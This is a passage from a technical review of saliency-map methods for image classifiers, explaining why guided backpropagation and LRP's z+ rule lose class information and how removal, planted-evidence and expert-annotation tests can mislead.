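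A related test uses a second network trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise more than 95% of its training images but only guess the labels of new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence in this network. The method's maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A plausible outline is therefore weak evidence of a good map.

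With Gradient×Input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The small network from the first section shows how this can happen. If another class has the opposite head weights (−2, 1, −1 and 1), every derivative changes sign, so a map of absolute values is identical for both classes. Gradient×Input also gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the stroke stands out even in a random network. Both checks should therefore use signed scores if the method produces them.

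### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only at the ReLU. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ the value it receives from the layer above in the backward pass.

| Method | Value passed down | Result in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $R$ if $y>0$, otherwise 0 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | $R$ if $R>0$, otherwise 0 | (0, 0) |
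| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $y>0$ and $R>0$, otherwise 0 | (2.4, 1) |

The condition $R>0$ amounts to a second ReLU on the backward pass.

Suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (3, 1). Eight filters point in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, −0.7) and their negatives. The network contains each filter twice, and the head adds one copy's output and subtracts the other's. The logit is therefore 0 for every image.

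The first four filters respond to the patch. In the gradient, the two copies of each filter cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative head weights, and the remaining four copies add up to (2.4, 1), which points in almost the same direction as the patch. Reversing the signs of all the head weights, as another class might, gives the same result. The map thus reproduces the patch even though the network's output doesn't depend on it. Deconvolution adds all eight directions, regardless of which filters responded, and gets zero.

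Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a general version for a random network with one convolutional layer and a dense head. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If $w$ is a filter, $V$ its head weight and $y$ now the patch, guided backpropagation adds up $\max(V,0)\,w$ over the filters that respond to the patch. With many filters, the average is close to its expected value, and because $V$ and $w$ are independent, this splits into two factors:

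$$\mathbb E[\max(V,0)]\;\cdot\;\mathbb E\bigl[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)\bigr]\;\propto\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The first factor is the same positive number for every class. In the second factor, the filters that respond all have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components perpendicular to it cancel by symmetry, which leaves a multiple of the patch. Adding the overlapping patches rebuilds the image. The result is only approximate because every patch is recovered at the same strength, and the proof assumes that the original patches were equally strong. For the gradient, the first factor is $\mathbb E[V]=0$, so only noise remains.

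Small filters make the copying easy. For a filter of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, the theory requires at most on the order of a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. In an experiment with random networks, 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer copy than 70,000 hidden units that were each connected to the whole image.

Deconvolution needs max pooling to produce a similar copy. Pooling usually sends the backward value to a position where the filter responded, so it largely replaces the condition $y>0$ that deconvolution omits. It sometimes picks the wrong positions, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in these maps.

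Trained filters respond to fewer patterns than random ones, so patches without those patterns disappear and the map shows mostly object edges. The class still has little effect on the map in a trained VGG-16. Nie and colleagues attribute this to units in the first dense layer having very similar weight histograms. This argument is weak, because two units can have the same histogram and respond to entirely different patterns.

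Their experiments are more convincing. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16's dense layers left the guided map almost unchanged, while randomizing those of its first convolutional layer blurred it. On 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than deconvolution or guided maps did. When a tiny change to a photograph made the network classify a panda as a busby (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed substantially, but the other two hardly did.

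### Why the z+ rule forgets the class

The z+ rule has no backward ReLU and loses information about the class for a different reason. For a given image, each layer of the backward pass multiplies the scores by a matrix. The matrix entries are the shares that units pass to their inputs, so none are negative.

In one example network, this matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) at every layer. One class starts with the scores (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). For comparison, the earlier example of errors that grow with depth under LRP-0 used the signed matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

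| Layers passed | z+, first class | z+, second class | Signed, first class | Signed, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 |
| 5 | 0.50016, 0.49984 | 0.49984, 0.50016 | 122, −121 | −121, 122 |

After five layers, both z+ results are within 0.0002 of (0.5, 0.5), because each layer divides the difference between the classes by five. The signed rule triples that difference at each layer, which keeps the classes distinct but produces large scores that nearly cancel.

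Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^{\mathsf T}$. Multiplying it by any starting scores $v$ gives

$$c\,(\gamma^{\mathsf T}v).$$

The class affects only the number in brackets, and scaling the map for display removes the effect of that number's size. The pattern $c$ still depends on the image and on the lower layers.

The proof tracks the angles between the columns of the product. Each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the largest angle can only stay the same or shrink. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The network behind the signed matrix above doesn't meet this condition because its z+ matrix is the identity, which has columns at right angles and never mixes the scores.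 Dense layers in real networks mix the scores strongly. In a simulation with positive random matrices in the shapes of VGG-16's layers, the columns became identical, up to rounding, after seven multiplications.

The study covered VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 200 validation images. It measured similarity with SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 under the converging methods, including z+ and the αβ rule with α = 2. Under other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomising the weights produced the same two groups.

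To find where information is lost, Sixt and colleagues replaced the scores in an upper layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated each set backward, and compared the directions of the results in lower layers. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified rule they tested; LRP-0 and DeepLIFT were exceptions. With the z+ rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. An αβ rule with α = 5 converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

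In convolutional layers, they computed this similarity separately at each position, so a value near 1 means that the mixture of feature maps at a position no longer depends on the starting scores. The scores at one position can still grow relative to those at another, especially early in the backward pass, before the filters have spread scores across the image.

DeepLIFT passes because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other. A contribution changes sign when it moves back through a negative weight. The final score is the sum of the positive and negative contributions, so opposite effects can still cancel as they do in the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed the interaction between positive and negative contributions, each kind had its own chain of matrices, and DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

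The defect may have gone unnoticed because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and readers expect the map to highlight it for any plausible class. The defect may also do little harm in some applications. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

### Alignment with the input

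*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation that covers both guided backpropagation, which rank-one convergence doesn't explain, and z+, which is outside the image-recovery proof. It defines a negative filtering rule as one that removes terms from the gradient's backward pass so that the result has a larger inner product with the layer's activations. Guided backpropagation does this by dropping negative backward values, and z+ by dropping negative weights.

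Such rules pull the map toward the input. In the eight-filter example, the cosine similarity between the guided result (2.4, 1) and the patch (3, 1) is 0.997. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of the image-recovery theorem for any random weights with no preferred direction, whether or not they are normally distributed. According to a second theorem, if the backward values at a hidden layer are already proportional to its activations, the map at the layer below aligns with the input at least as well as it would from random backward values. This theorem assumes that the filters are at right angles to each other and equally long, which is nearly true of random networks but less so of trained ones.

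Measurements on VGG-16 fit this account. The more layers used a filtering rule, the more the map resembled the image, and the effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. Randomising the top layers doesn't disrupt this process, so the map still resembles the image.

Zheng and colleagues also present three experiments against the earlier theories, with varying force:

- Weights drawn from a ring, which have no preferred direction but are not normally distributed, aligned as well as normal ones. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 did worse. This extends the theorem of Nie and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because that theorem never claimed that other distributions fail.
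- Setting most of the upper weights to zero changed the maps much more than randomising them did, which they read as evidence against rank-one convergence. But deleting nearly all the weights tends to create columns that are zero or at right angles, and the convergence theorem excludes both.
- Starting the backward pass from the largest 10% of a layer's activations or from the smallest 10% gave different maps for low layers but the same map for high ones. This counts against the idea that large activations determine the map. For z+, however, it is also what rank-one convergence predicts.

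The alignment account is therefore broader than earlier accounts, but the experiments don't refute them. It also suggests that a guided map can show which parts of an image still activate the network at a given depth, even if it cannot show which class they support. In one photograph of a bird, for example, the low layers lost the colours and the high layers lost the branches behind the bird.

### What the randomisation check can establish

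A map can change under randomisation and still be useless. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise gets one of the best possible scores. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C=0.001$, the factor is 0.01, and the check reads this as a strong response to the weights. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

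A good map may also stay partly the same when weights are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them. In a ResNet, a skip connection also carries activations past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed.

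Large activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a unit has random weights with mean zero and receives equal numbers of large and small activations, with the large ones at least ten times the size of the small ones. If the total contribution of the large activations is positive, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most about 3%.

Binder and several co-authors helped develop LRP, which does poorly in the randomisation check, but they also tested the methods experimentally. They blurred the highest-scored patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients. Binder et al. conclude that the randomisation check should be used only to establish whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that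 pass.

This conclusion seems right, but failing the class check is still a fault in a map. The class check uses the same trained network twice, so random weights and surviving skip connections are not an issue. Features that no class uses may stay dark in both maps, but the maps for "cat" and "dog" should still differ in a picture of both animals. High scores in removal tests don't show that a map depends on the class, because removing the object usually lowers the output whether or not the map is specific to that object's class.

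The choice of images can also distort the check. On handwritten digits, the maps for a random network and a trained one may both show the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks with a distracting object. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one.

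Yona and Greenfeld infer that the check gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. Their examples show that guided maps can depend on training, which agrees with the finding that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the image. But they compare separately trained networks, and never compare one network's maps for two classes present in the same image. A guided map could therefore pass their test by reflecting the convolutional layers, without depending on the head. Comparing a trained network with a fully random one can't separate these two kinds of dependence, but randomising one layer at a time can.

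*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations themselves, using the probability that each network gives to every route of the game's token. The Hellinger distance between two networks is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}},$$

where $P(\zeta)$ and $Q(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of route $\zeta$ in the two networks. It is 0 if all the probabilities match and 1 if the networks share no route. As *Playing the Network Backward* randomised layers from the top, the distance rose sharply at the first one and stayed near the level of a completely random network. The maps changed less. On VGG-16, the LRP-ε map of a completely random network still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the original. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with a correlation of at most 0.19 in size.

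The backward pass can therefore respond strongly to the weights even if summing over all the paths to each pixel hides most of that response. This helps locate the failure but is of little use to someone who sees only the map. The distance may also be large for many weight changes that hardly affect the prediction, so a large distance doesn't make a map more trustworthy.

### Remedies

A contrastive map subtracts the evidence for other classes. Contrastive LRP starts with the target's logit $z_t$ and gives each of the other $N-1$ classes a score of $-z_t/(N-1)$. With a thousand classes and the target "cat", a competing class such as "dog" gets the same small penalty as "submarine", even when there is no submarine in the image.

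Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use the derivative of the target's probability instead. If $p_t$ is that probability and $p_n$ the probability of another class, the starting scores are

$$p_t(1-p_t)\ \text{for the target},\qquad -p_tp_n\ \text{for each other class}.$$

For a picture with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for everything else together, the cat starts with 0.24, the dog with −0.18 and the rest with −0.06, so the strongest competitor gets the largest penalty. In the VGG-16 examples, this removes a spider almost entirely from the map for "spider web". The method does poorly when the target fills the whole picture. It also does poorly when the target is only a minor part of the picture, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert, because the competing objects outweigh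 it.

Both methods still use z+ below the output, so the convergence continues. In the two-unit example, the difference between the two classes is 0.00032 after five layers. Rescaling makes it visible again, but after about eleven layers it would be smaller than single-precision rounding error. More seriously, once the shared pattern cancels, the next most persistent pattern tends to dominate what remains, so the contrasts between different pairs of classes may all look alike apart from their sign. Comparing two unrelated contrasts, such as cat minus dog and sofa minus lamp, is a useful test for this.

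Mixed rules delay the convergence by using LRP-0 in the dense layers, which is why Kohlbrenner and colleagues could separate the dog from the cat. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that these maps respond to the upper weights, but mainly by making whole areas stronger or weaker. The fine detail inside an area hardly changes, because the αβ rule in the convolutional layers still converges. A reader can use such a map to see which object supports a class, but can't conclude much from whether it highlights an ear or an eye.

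Mixed rules help less on ResNet-50. It has only one dense layer, and its average pooling gives every position of the last feature maps the same derivative. The last grid is only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix scores from most of the image. Sixt and colleagues still found convergence across the whole image.

Keeping positive and negative signals apart is a third approach. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a ReLU network as the difference of two networks whose weights are all non-negative, using the identity

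$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b.$$

For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, the positive signal is 2 and the negative signal is 1, and their difference is the correct output, 1. If $x_2$ rises to 3, both signals are 3 and the output is 0. An ordinary backward pass passes no gradient through this inactive unit, but the split version still shows that large signals cancelled there.

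Non-negative weights also restore the conditions for rank-one convergence. Backward values in the split network grow very large, so Zimmermann and Loho subtract part of the growth at each layer, controlled by a setting α (unrelated to the α of the αβ rule). Nothing is subtracted at α = 0, and the result at α = 0.5 is a multiple of the ordinary gradient. With a gradient-based version on VGG-16, the peak of the map fell on the object in 94.7% of images at α = 0.4 and 89.8% at α = 0.5, but only 40.1% at α = 0, below the 45.8% for random scores. The maps at α = 0 were also by far the most stable when noise was added to the image. Both results would be expected if the maps had converged to a nearly fixed pattern.

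The same approach gives two other methods: SplitCAM, which multiplies the corrected backward values by the activations, much as LayerCAM does, and SplitLRP, which applies LRP to the split network. On 566 test images, SplitCAM's best peak accuracy on VGG-16 was 93.8%, against 88.7% for guided backpropagation, the best of the older methods. On ResNet18, SplitCAM led LayerCAM by only 0.1 percentage points. SplitLRP did much worse on ResNet18, with 58.7% against 85.2% for ordinary LRP-γ, and removing its highest-scored pixels lowered the logit less than removing random pixels did.

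These comparisons measure location, removal and stability, and a map that ignored the class could still do well on location and stability. SplitLRP is the more doubtful of the two methods because it propagates only non-negative shares and its selected versions use only the positive scores. The class check takes only one more backward pass, so it is worth running before using SplitLRP.

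## Testing a map against removal, planted evidence and expert marks

A saliency map can depend on the class and the trained weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. To find such errors, researchers compare maps with the change in the network's output when they remove pixels, with evidence they planted themselves, and with regions that experts marked. A good map can fail any of these tests, and a bad map can pass.

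### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion scores used to compare RISE with Grad-CAM are areas under curves. The deletion curve shows the network's output as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scored, and the insertion curve shows it as pixels are restored in the same order. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

The small network from the first section has a logit of 7 with both lit pixels, 5 with the brighter one alone, and −1 otherwise. With black as the replacement, its two possible orders give these curves:

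| Order | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter pixel first | 7, −1, −1 | 1 | −1, 5, 7 | 4 |
| Dimmer pixel first | 7, 5, −1 | 4 | −1, −1, 7 | 1 |

The areas are calculated with straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis from 0 to 1. Putting the brighter pixel first is better on both measures.

Gradient×Input, removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all rank the brighter pixel first, so they all get a deletion area of 1, although their scores for that pixel range from 6.5 to 9. The curves depend only on the order of the scores, so a map can have the best possible deletion score and still have a large approximation error.

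The area also depends on the network. If either of two pixels is enough for an output of 1, as in the saturating function, the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 and the area is 0.75 for every map. If the network needs both pixels, the curve is 1, 0, 0 and the area is 0.25. Deletion scores can therefore be compared only for the same network and images, and they mean little without the score of a random deletion order.

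*Less is More* (2025) prefers these scores to human judgement because they are objective. The arithmetic is objective, but whoever runs the test chooses the replacement, the patch size and the output to record. Some methods also optimise what the test measures. The search in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* picks regions that give the class a high probability when the rest of the image is missing, which is what an insertion curve records. A high insertion score for such a method confirms that the search worked but is not independent evidence.

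### How the replacement and the patch size change the result

The choice of replacement can reverse the correct order of importance of two pixels. In the small network, the brightest pixel matters more than its black neighbour if the replacement is black, but less if the replacement is 3.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the influence of the replacement on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer and classified only 57% of the 116 test samples correctly, but the deletion test works as it does for a convolutional network. They used a "black" value far below any in the test scans, a "white" value far above, the lowest intensity in each scan, and attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch entirely. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

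| Order | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM looks slightly worse than a random order, but the four scores are too close to separate. The extreme black value probably disrupts the network wherever it appears, so a random order lowers the output almost as fast as a good one. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats the random order by 0.095 and Grad-CAM by 0.176. A convolutional network has no simple equivalent of attention masking, because its filters read every position and removed patches must be replaced with some value.

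HiResCAM is provably exact for some convolutional networks, but the proof does not cover this architecture, so Grad-CAM's lead over HiResCAM does not contradict it. Much of the lead seems to come from information about the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, Grad-CAM's score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random, while HiResCAM's rose only from 0.417 to 0.421.

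Patch size can reverse a ranking too. Suppose one patch contains two pixels with scores of 5 and −4, and another contains two pixels that each score 1. A test that removes single pixels starts in the first patch. A test that removes whole patches starts with the second, because its scores add up to 2 and the first patch's add up to 1. This matters most for methods like Gradient×Input, whose scores change sign from pixel to pixel.

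Fine maps can score much better than coarse ones on deletion and insertion tests. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, sends the final feature maps of a ConvNeXt-Base back to the pixels through the network's derivatives, with small trained corrections that rescale the signal between stages, and then combines the results into one map using the class's head weights. On bird photographs, this map had a deletion score of 0.164, against 0.409 for the best of three CAM-type maps, and an insertion score of 0.762, against 0.628. On photographs of cats and dogs, its deletion score was 0.384, against 0.571.

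Part of this lead comes from a real advantage in resolution. A pixel-level map can mark a bill and an eye for removal at the same time, while a CAM-type map marks one broad region. But removing scattered pixels also creates artificial edges all over the image, which could confuse the network even if those pixels held no evidence. Removing single pixels in random order would show how much of the drop comes from the holes themselves. Shu also trained the corrections to reproduce the input image, so fine detail in the map doesn't prove that the classifier used that detail.

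### Retraining and less artificial gaps

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so when the network's output falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliarity of the altered image.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to rule out the second cause. Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-scored pixels in all training and test images, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. For several saliency methods, the fall was close to that from replacing pixels in random order.

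However, the map explains the original network, not the new one. Birchfield's classifier, for example, relied on a white square in the corner of every car picture. A correct map would lead ROAR to erase the square. The new network would then learn to recognise the cars themselves, so its accuracy would stay high and the map would score badly.

The gaps can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", reduces this leak without retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the hole harder to detect. The filled area looks less artificial than a grey square, but a smooth patch in a feathered wing is still unusual.

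Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, instead accustom the network to gaps whose position is random. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the network on images, half of which lack one randomly chosen patch. Because chance alone decides the position, the hole contains no information about the class. The test then removes each patch in turn, records the drop in the logit, adds up the map's scores inside each patch, and compares the two rankings. With $n$ patches and a difference of $d$ between a patch's two ranks, the rank correlation is

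$$r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose four patches have drops of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the map gives them 3, 4, 1 and 0. The first two patches have swapped ranks, so $r = 1-12/60 = 0.8$. This directly measures approximation error, at least in the ranking, against the effect of removing a single patch.

Removing the most damaging patch lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9% before fine-tuning and from 76.9% to 54.0% afterward, so fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the original loss. Some of that third was probably due to the altered images being unfamiliar to the network, though the network may also have learned to use other parts of the object.

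Once the network had been trained on images with gaps, the choice of replacement hardly affected the ranking of methods. The ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur. Patch size had more influence. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to rank reliably.

The test requires about seven hours of fine-tuning for a ResNet-50, so it evaluates a slightly altered network. The fine-tuned network's probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The test also misses evidence that appears in two places, because it removes one patch at a time.

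### Image grids and disconnected networks

Planting evidence avoids having to choose a replacement value for removed pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) place four photographs from different classes in a two-by-two grid. The network recognises each photograph on its own with a confidence of at least 0.99. They compute a map for one class and measure the share of its positive scores that falls in that class's quarter. A map with a positive total of 6 in the correct quarter and 2, 1 and 1 in the others scores 0.6, and an even map scores 0.25.

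A correct map can still get a low score. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur of one may raise the logit of the other. Rao and colleagues built a stricter version in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone and has its own head. Three of the four photographs then cannot affect the chosen output, so any saliency the map assigns to them is an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

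Grad-CAM fails this stricter test. It highlights both corners, although only one affects the output, for the same reason that it highlighted the dead zone of the masked VGG-16. Gradient×Input and integrated gradients do almost perfectly, because the derivative with respect to the pixels of a disconnected photograph is zero. In the ordinary grid, by contrast, Grad-CAM at the last layer does well, while the two gradient methods, applied at the pixels, place positive scores almost as often outside the correct quarter as inside it.

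Much of that reversal comes from the layer at which the methods stop. When Rao and colleagues computed Gradient×Input and integrated gradients at the last convolutional layer too, both located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG networks without batch normalisation, blurring the pixel-level maps with a standard deviation of up to about 64 pixels concentrated positive scores in the correct quarter. Smoothed integrated gradients located it better than Grad-CAM while still explaining the whole network. Smoothing did not help Gradient×Input on networks with batch normalisation, probably because centring the values makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random.

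*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) added LRP and deeper networks. LRP with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layers, z+ in the convolutional layers and zB at the pixels scored highest overall in the ordinary grid and did well at every depth. This fits the finding that mixed rules can identify which object supports a class. It does not show that the fine detail is right, because the test only measures which quarter has the scores. The test also ignores negative scores, which favors z+.

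LRP's good result in the disconnected version also depends on how the programmer wrote the network. Suppose one unit computes $a+b$, another computes $b$, and the output is their difference, which always equals $a$. With $a=b=1$, the z+ rule assigns the whole output to the first unit and passes half of it to $b$, even though $b$ doesn't affect the output. LRP-0 gives $b$ a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Similarly, a disconnected photograph could receive z+ scores if the same function were computed by a network written this way.

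### Synthetic scenes and planted signals

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A network answers a question about a scene, and the objects the question is about form the correct region. If that region has 1,000 pixels, the test counts how many of the map's 1,000 highest-scored pixels fall inside it.

| Method | All correct answers | Correct answers, region above 1,000 pixels |
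|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Excitation backpropagation is closely related to the z+ rule. Its results and those of LRP hardly depend on the size of the region, while integrated gradients do much better on large regions. A benchmark with large objects would therefore make the methods look more alike. The ground truth also marks the object a person needs to answer the question, but a network could still have found some other cue.

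*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each bird assembled from a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey square in its place, and measure how the network's output changes.

Hesse and colleagues compared this benchmark with three removal tests on photographs. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | One patch removed, fine-tuned network | One patch removed, original network | Patches removed in order | FunnyBirds |
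|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.545 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| LayerCAM | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.523 | 0.554 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.576 |

Grad-CAM scores highest in the two columns where the gaps are unfamiliar to the network, and integrated gradients score highest in the other two. Gradient×Input is last in all four. The FunnyBirds scores are too close together for their order to mean much. The first column should matter most to someone who wants to know what removing a region would do, and even the best method there scores only 0.255.

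Removing patches in order also favoured maps that discard the sign. Taking absolute values raised Gradient×Input from 0.124 to 0.242 in that column, but lowered integrated gradients with a zero baseline from 0.196 to 0.111 in the first column. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a map describes the network's behaviour near the original image, while the later steps of a deletion curve test the network on an image that has mostly been removed. When they recomputed the map after every step, the signed versions of Gradient×Input and both types of integrated gradients performed best. A map can therefore score poorly on a standard deletion curve because it is accurate only near the image it explains.

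Their results on architecture agree with the earlier account of biases. Removing batch normalisation improved the scores of every method they tested, and removing the remaining biases improved nearly all of them again. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from separate small patches, scored 0.797 in the first test, but its accuracy after fine-tuning was 68.4%, compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50. A B-cos network scored 0.314, with 75.8% accuracy.

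Planted signals also work with a user's own data. In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, Imran (2026) added artificial signals to real radio telescope recordings to test a network that searches for signs of alien technology. Imran knew the path of each signal, and so could compare the Grad-CAM scores along it with those along other paths. For a pulsed signal that the network missed, the scores along the signal's path were 2.81 times as high as those along other paths, and they were higher in all 12 samples.

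Imran then erased the highlighted regions, having decided in advance that the map would pass if erasing the top three undid at least half of the signal's effect on the output in at least 9 of 12 samples. The three groups of detected signals all failed, with 3, 4 and 7 samples reaching that level. Erasing six regions undid 68% to 85% of the effect on average, against 0% to 12% for random regions, but Imran looked at six regions only after the three-region test, so this is weaker evidence. For the missed pulses, erasing the highlighted regions raised the output more than erasing random ones in 10 of 12 samples, so the map had located the signal but had not shown that parts of it lowered the output.

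### Comparison with expert marks

Medical studies often compare a map with the region that a specialist outlined. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Saporta and colleagues compared chest X-ray maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists who outlined the same findings. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes.

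Resolution alone could cause part of that gap. One cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If a nodule of 20 × 20 pixels lies inside one cell and the map marks only that cell, the intersection over union with a radiologist's outline is 400/1,024, or 0.39, even though the grid allows nothing more precise.

A more basic problem is that the expert marks the disease, while the map should mark what the network used. For example, many training images of collapsed lungs may contain a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, so a network can learn to look for the tube.

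| The network relies on | The map highlights | Comparison with the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| The lung | The lung | Match |
| The lung | The drain | Mismatch, because the map is wrong |
| The drain | The drain | Mismatch, because the network is wrong |
| The drain | The lung | Match by luck |

Overlap with the expert marks cannot distinguish between the two mismatches or between the two matches, but two more runs of the network often can, one with the drain hidden and one with the affected part of the lung hidden. If the output falls only when the drain is hidden, the network relies on the drain, whatever the map highlights.

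A map can easily match an expert's marks by luck, because lesions and animals tend to be near the centre of a picture, and any map that favours the centre or strong edges will overlap with them. In the breast MRI study, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant example, yet their deletion scores over the whole test set differed widely. On Shu's bird images, Score-CAM matched the birds' outlines best, with a mean intersection over union of 0.576 against 0.319 for Shu's map, but Shu's map did far better at deletion. If a network recognises a species by its bill, an accurate map of what the network uses need not cover the whole bird.

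Papers still treat a plausible map as evidence about the network. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.52% accuracy in *AgroVisNet*. They conclude from Grad-CAM maps that its predictions rest on diseased parts of the leaf instead of the background. That may well be true, but hiding the lesions on a few hundred test images and counting how many predictions change would give much stronger evidence.

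### Small changes and constant shifts

A map can also change when the prediction does not. The linear regions of a deep ReLU network are so small that even slight random noise can change the derivative. An attacker can search for a change to the input that is too small to see and greatly alters the map while keeping the output almost constant.

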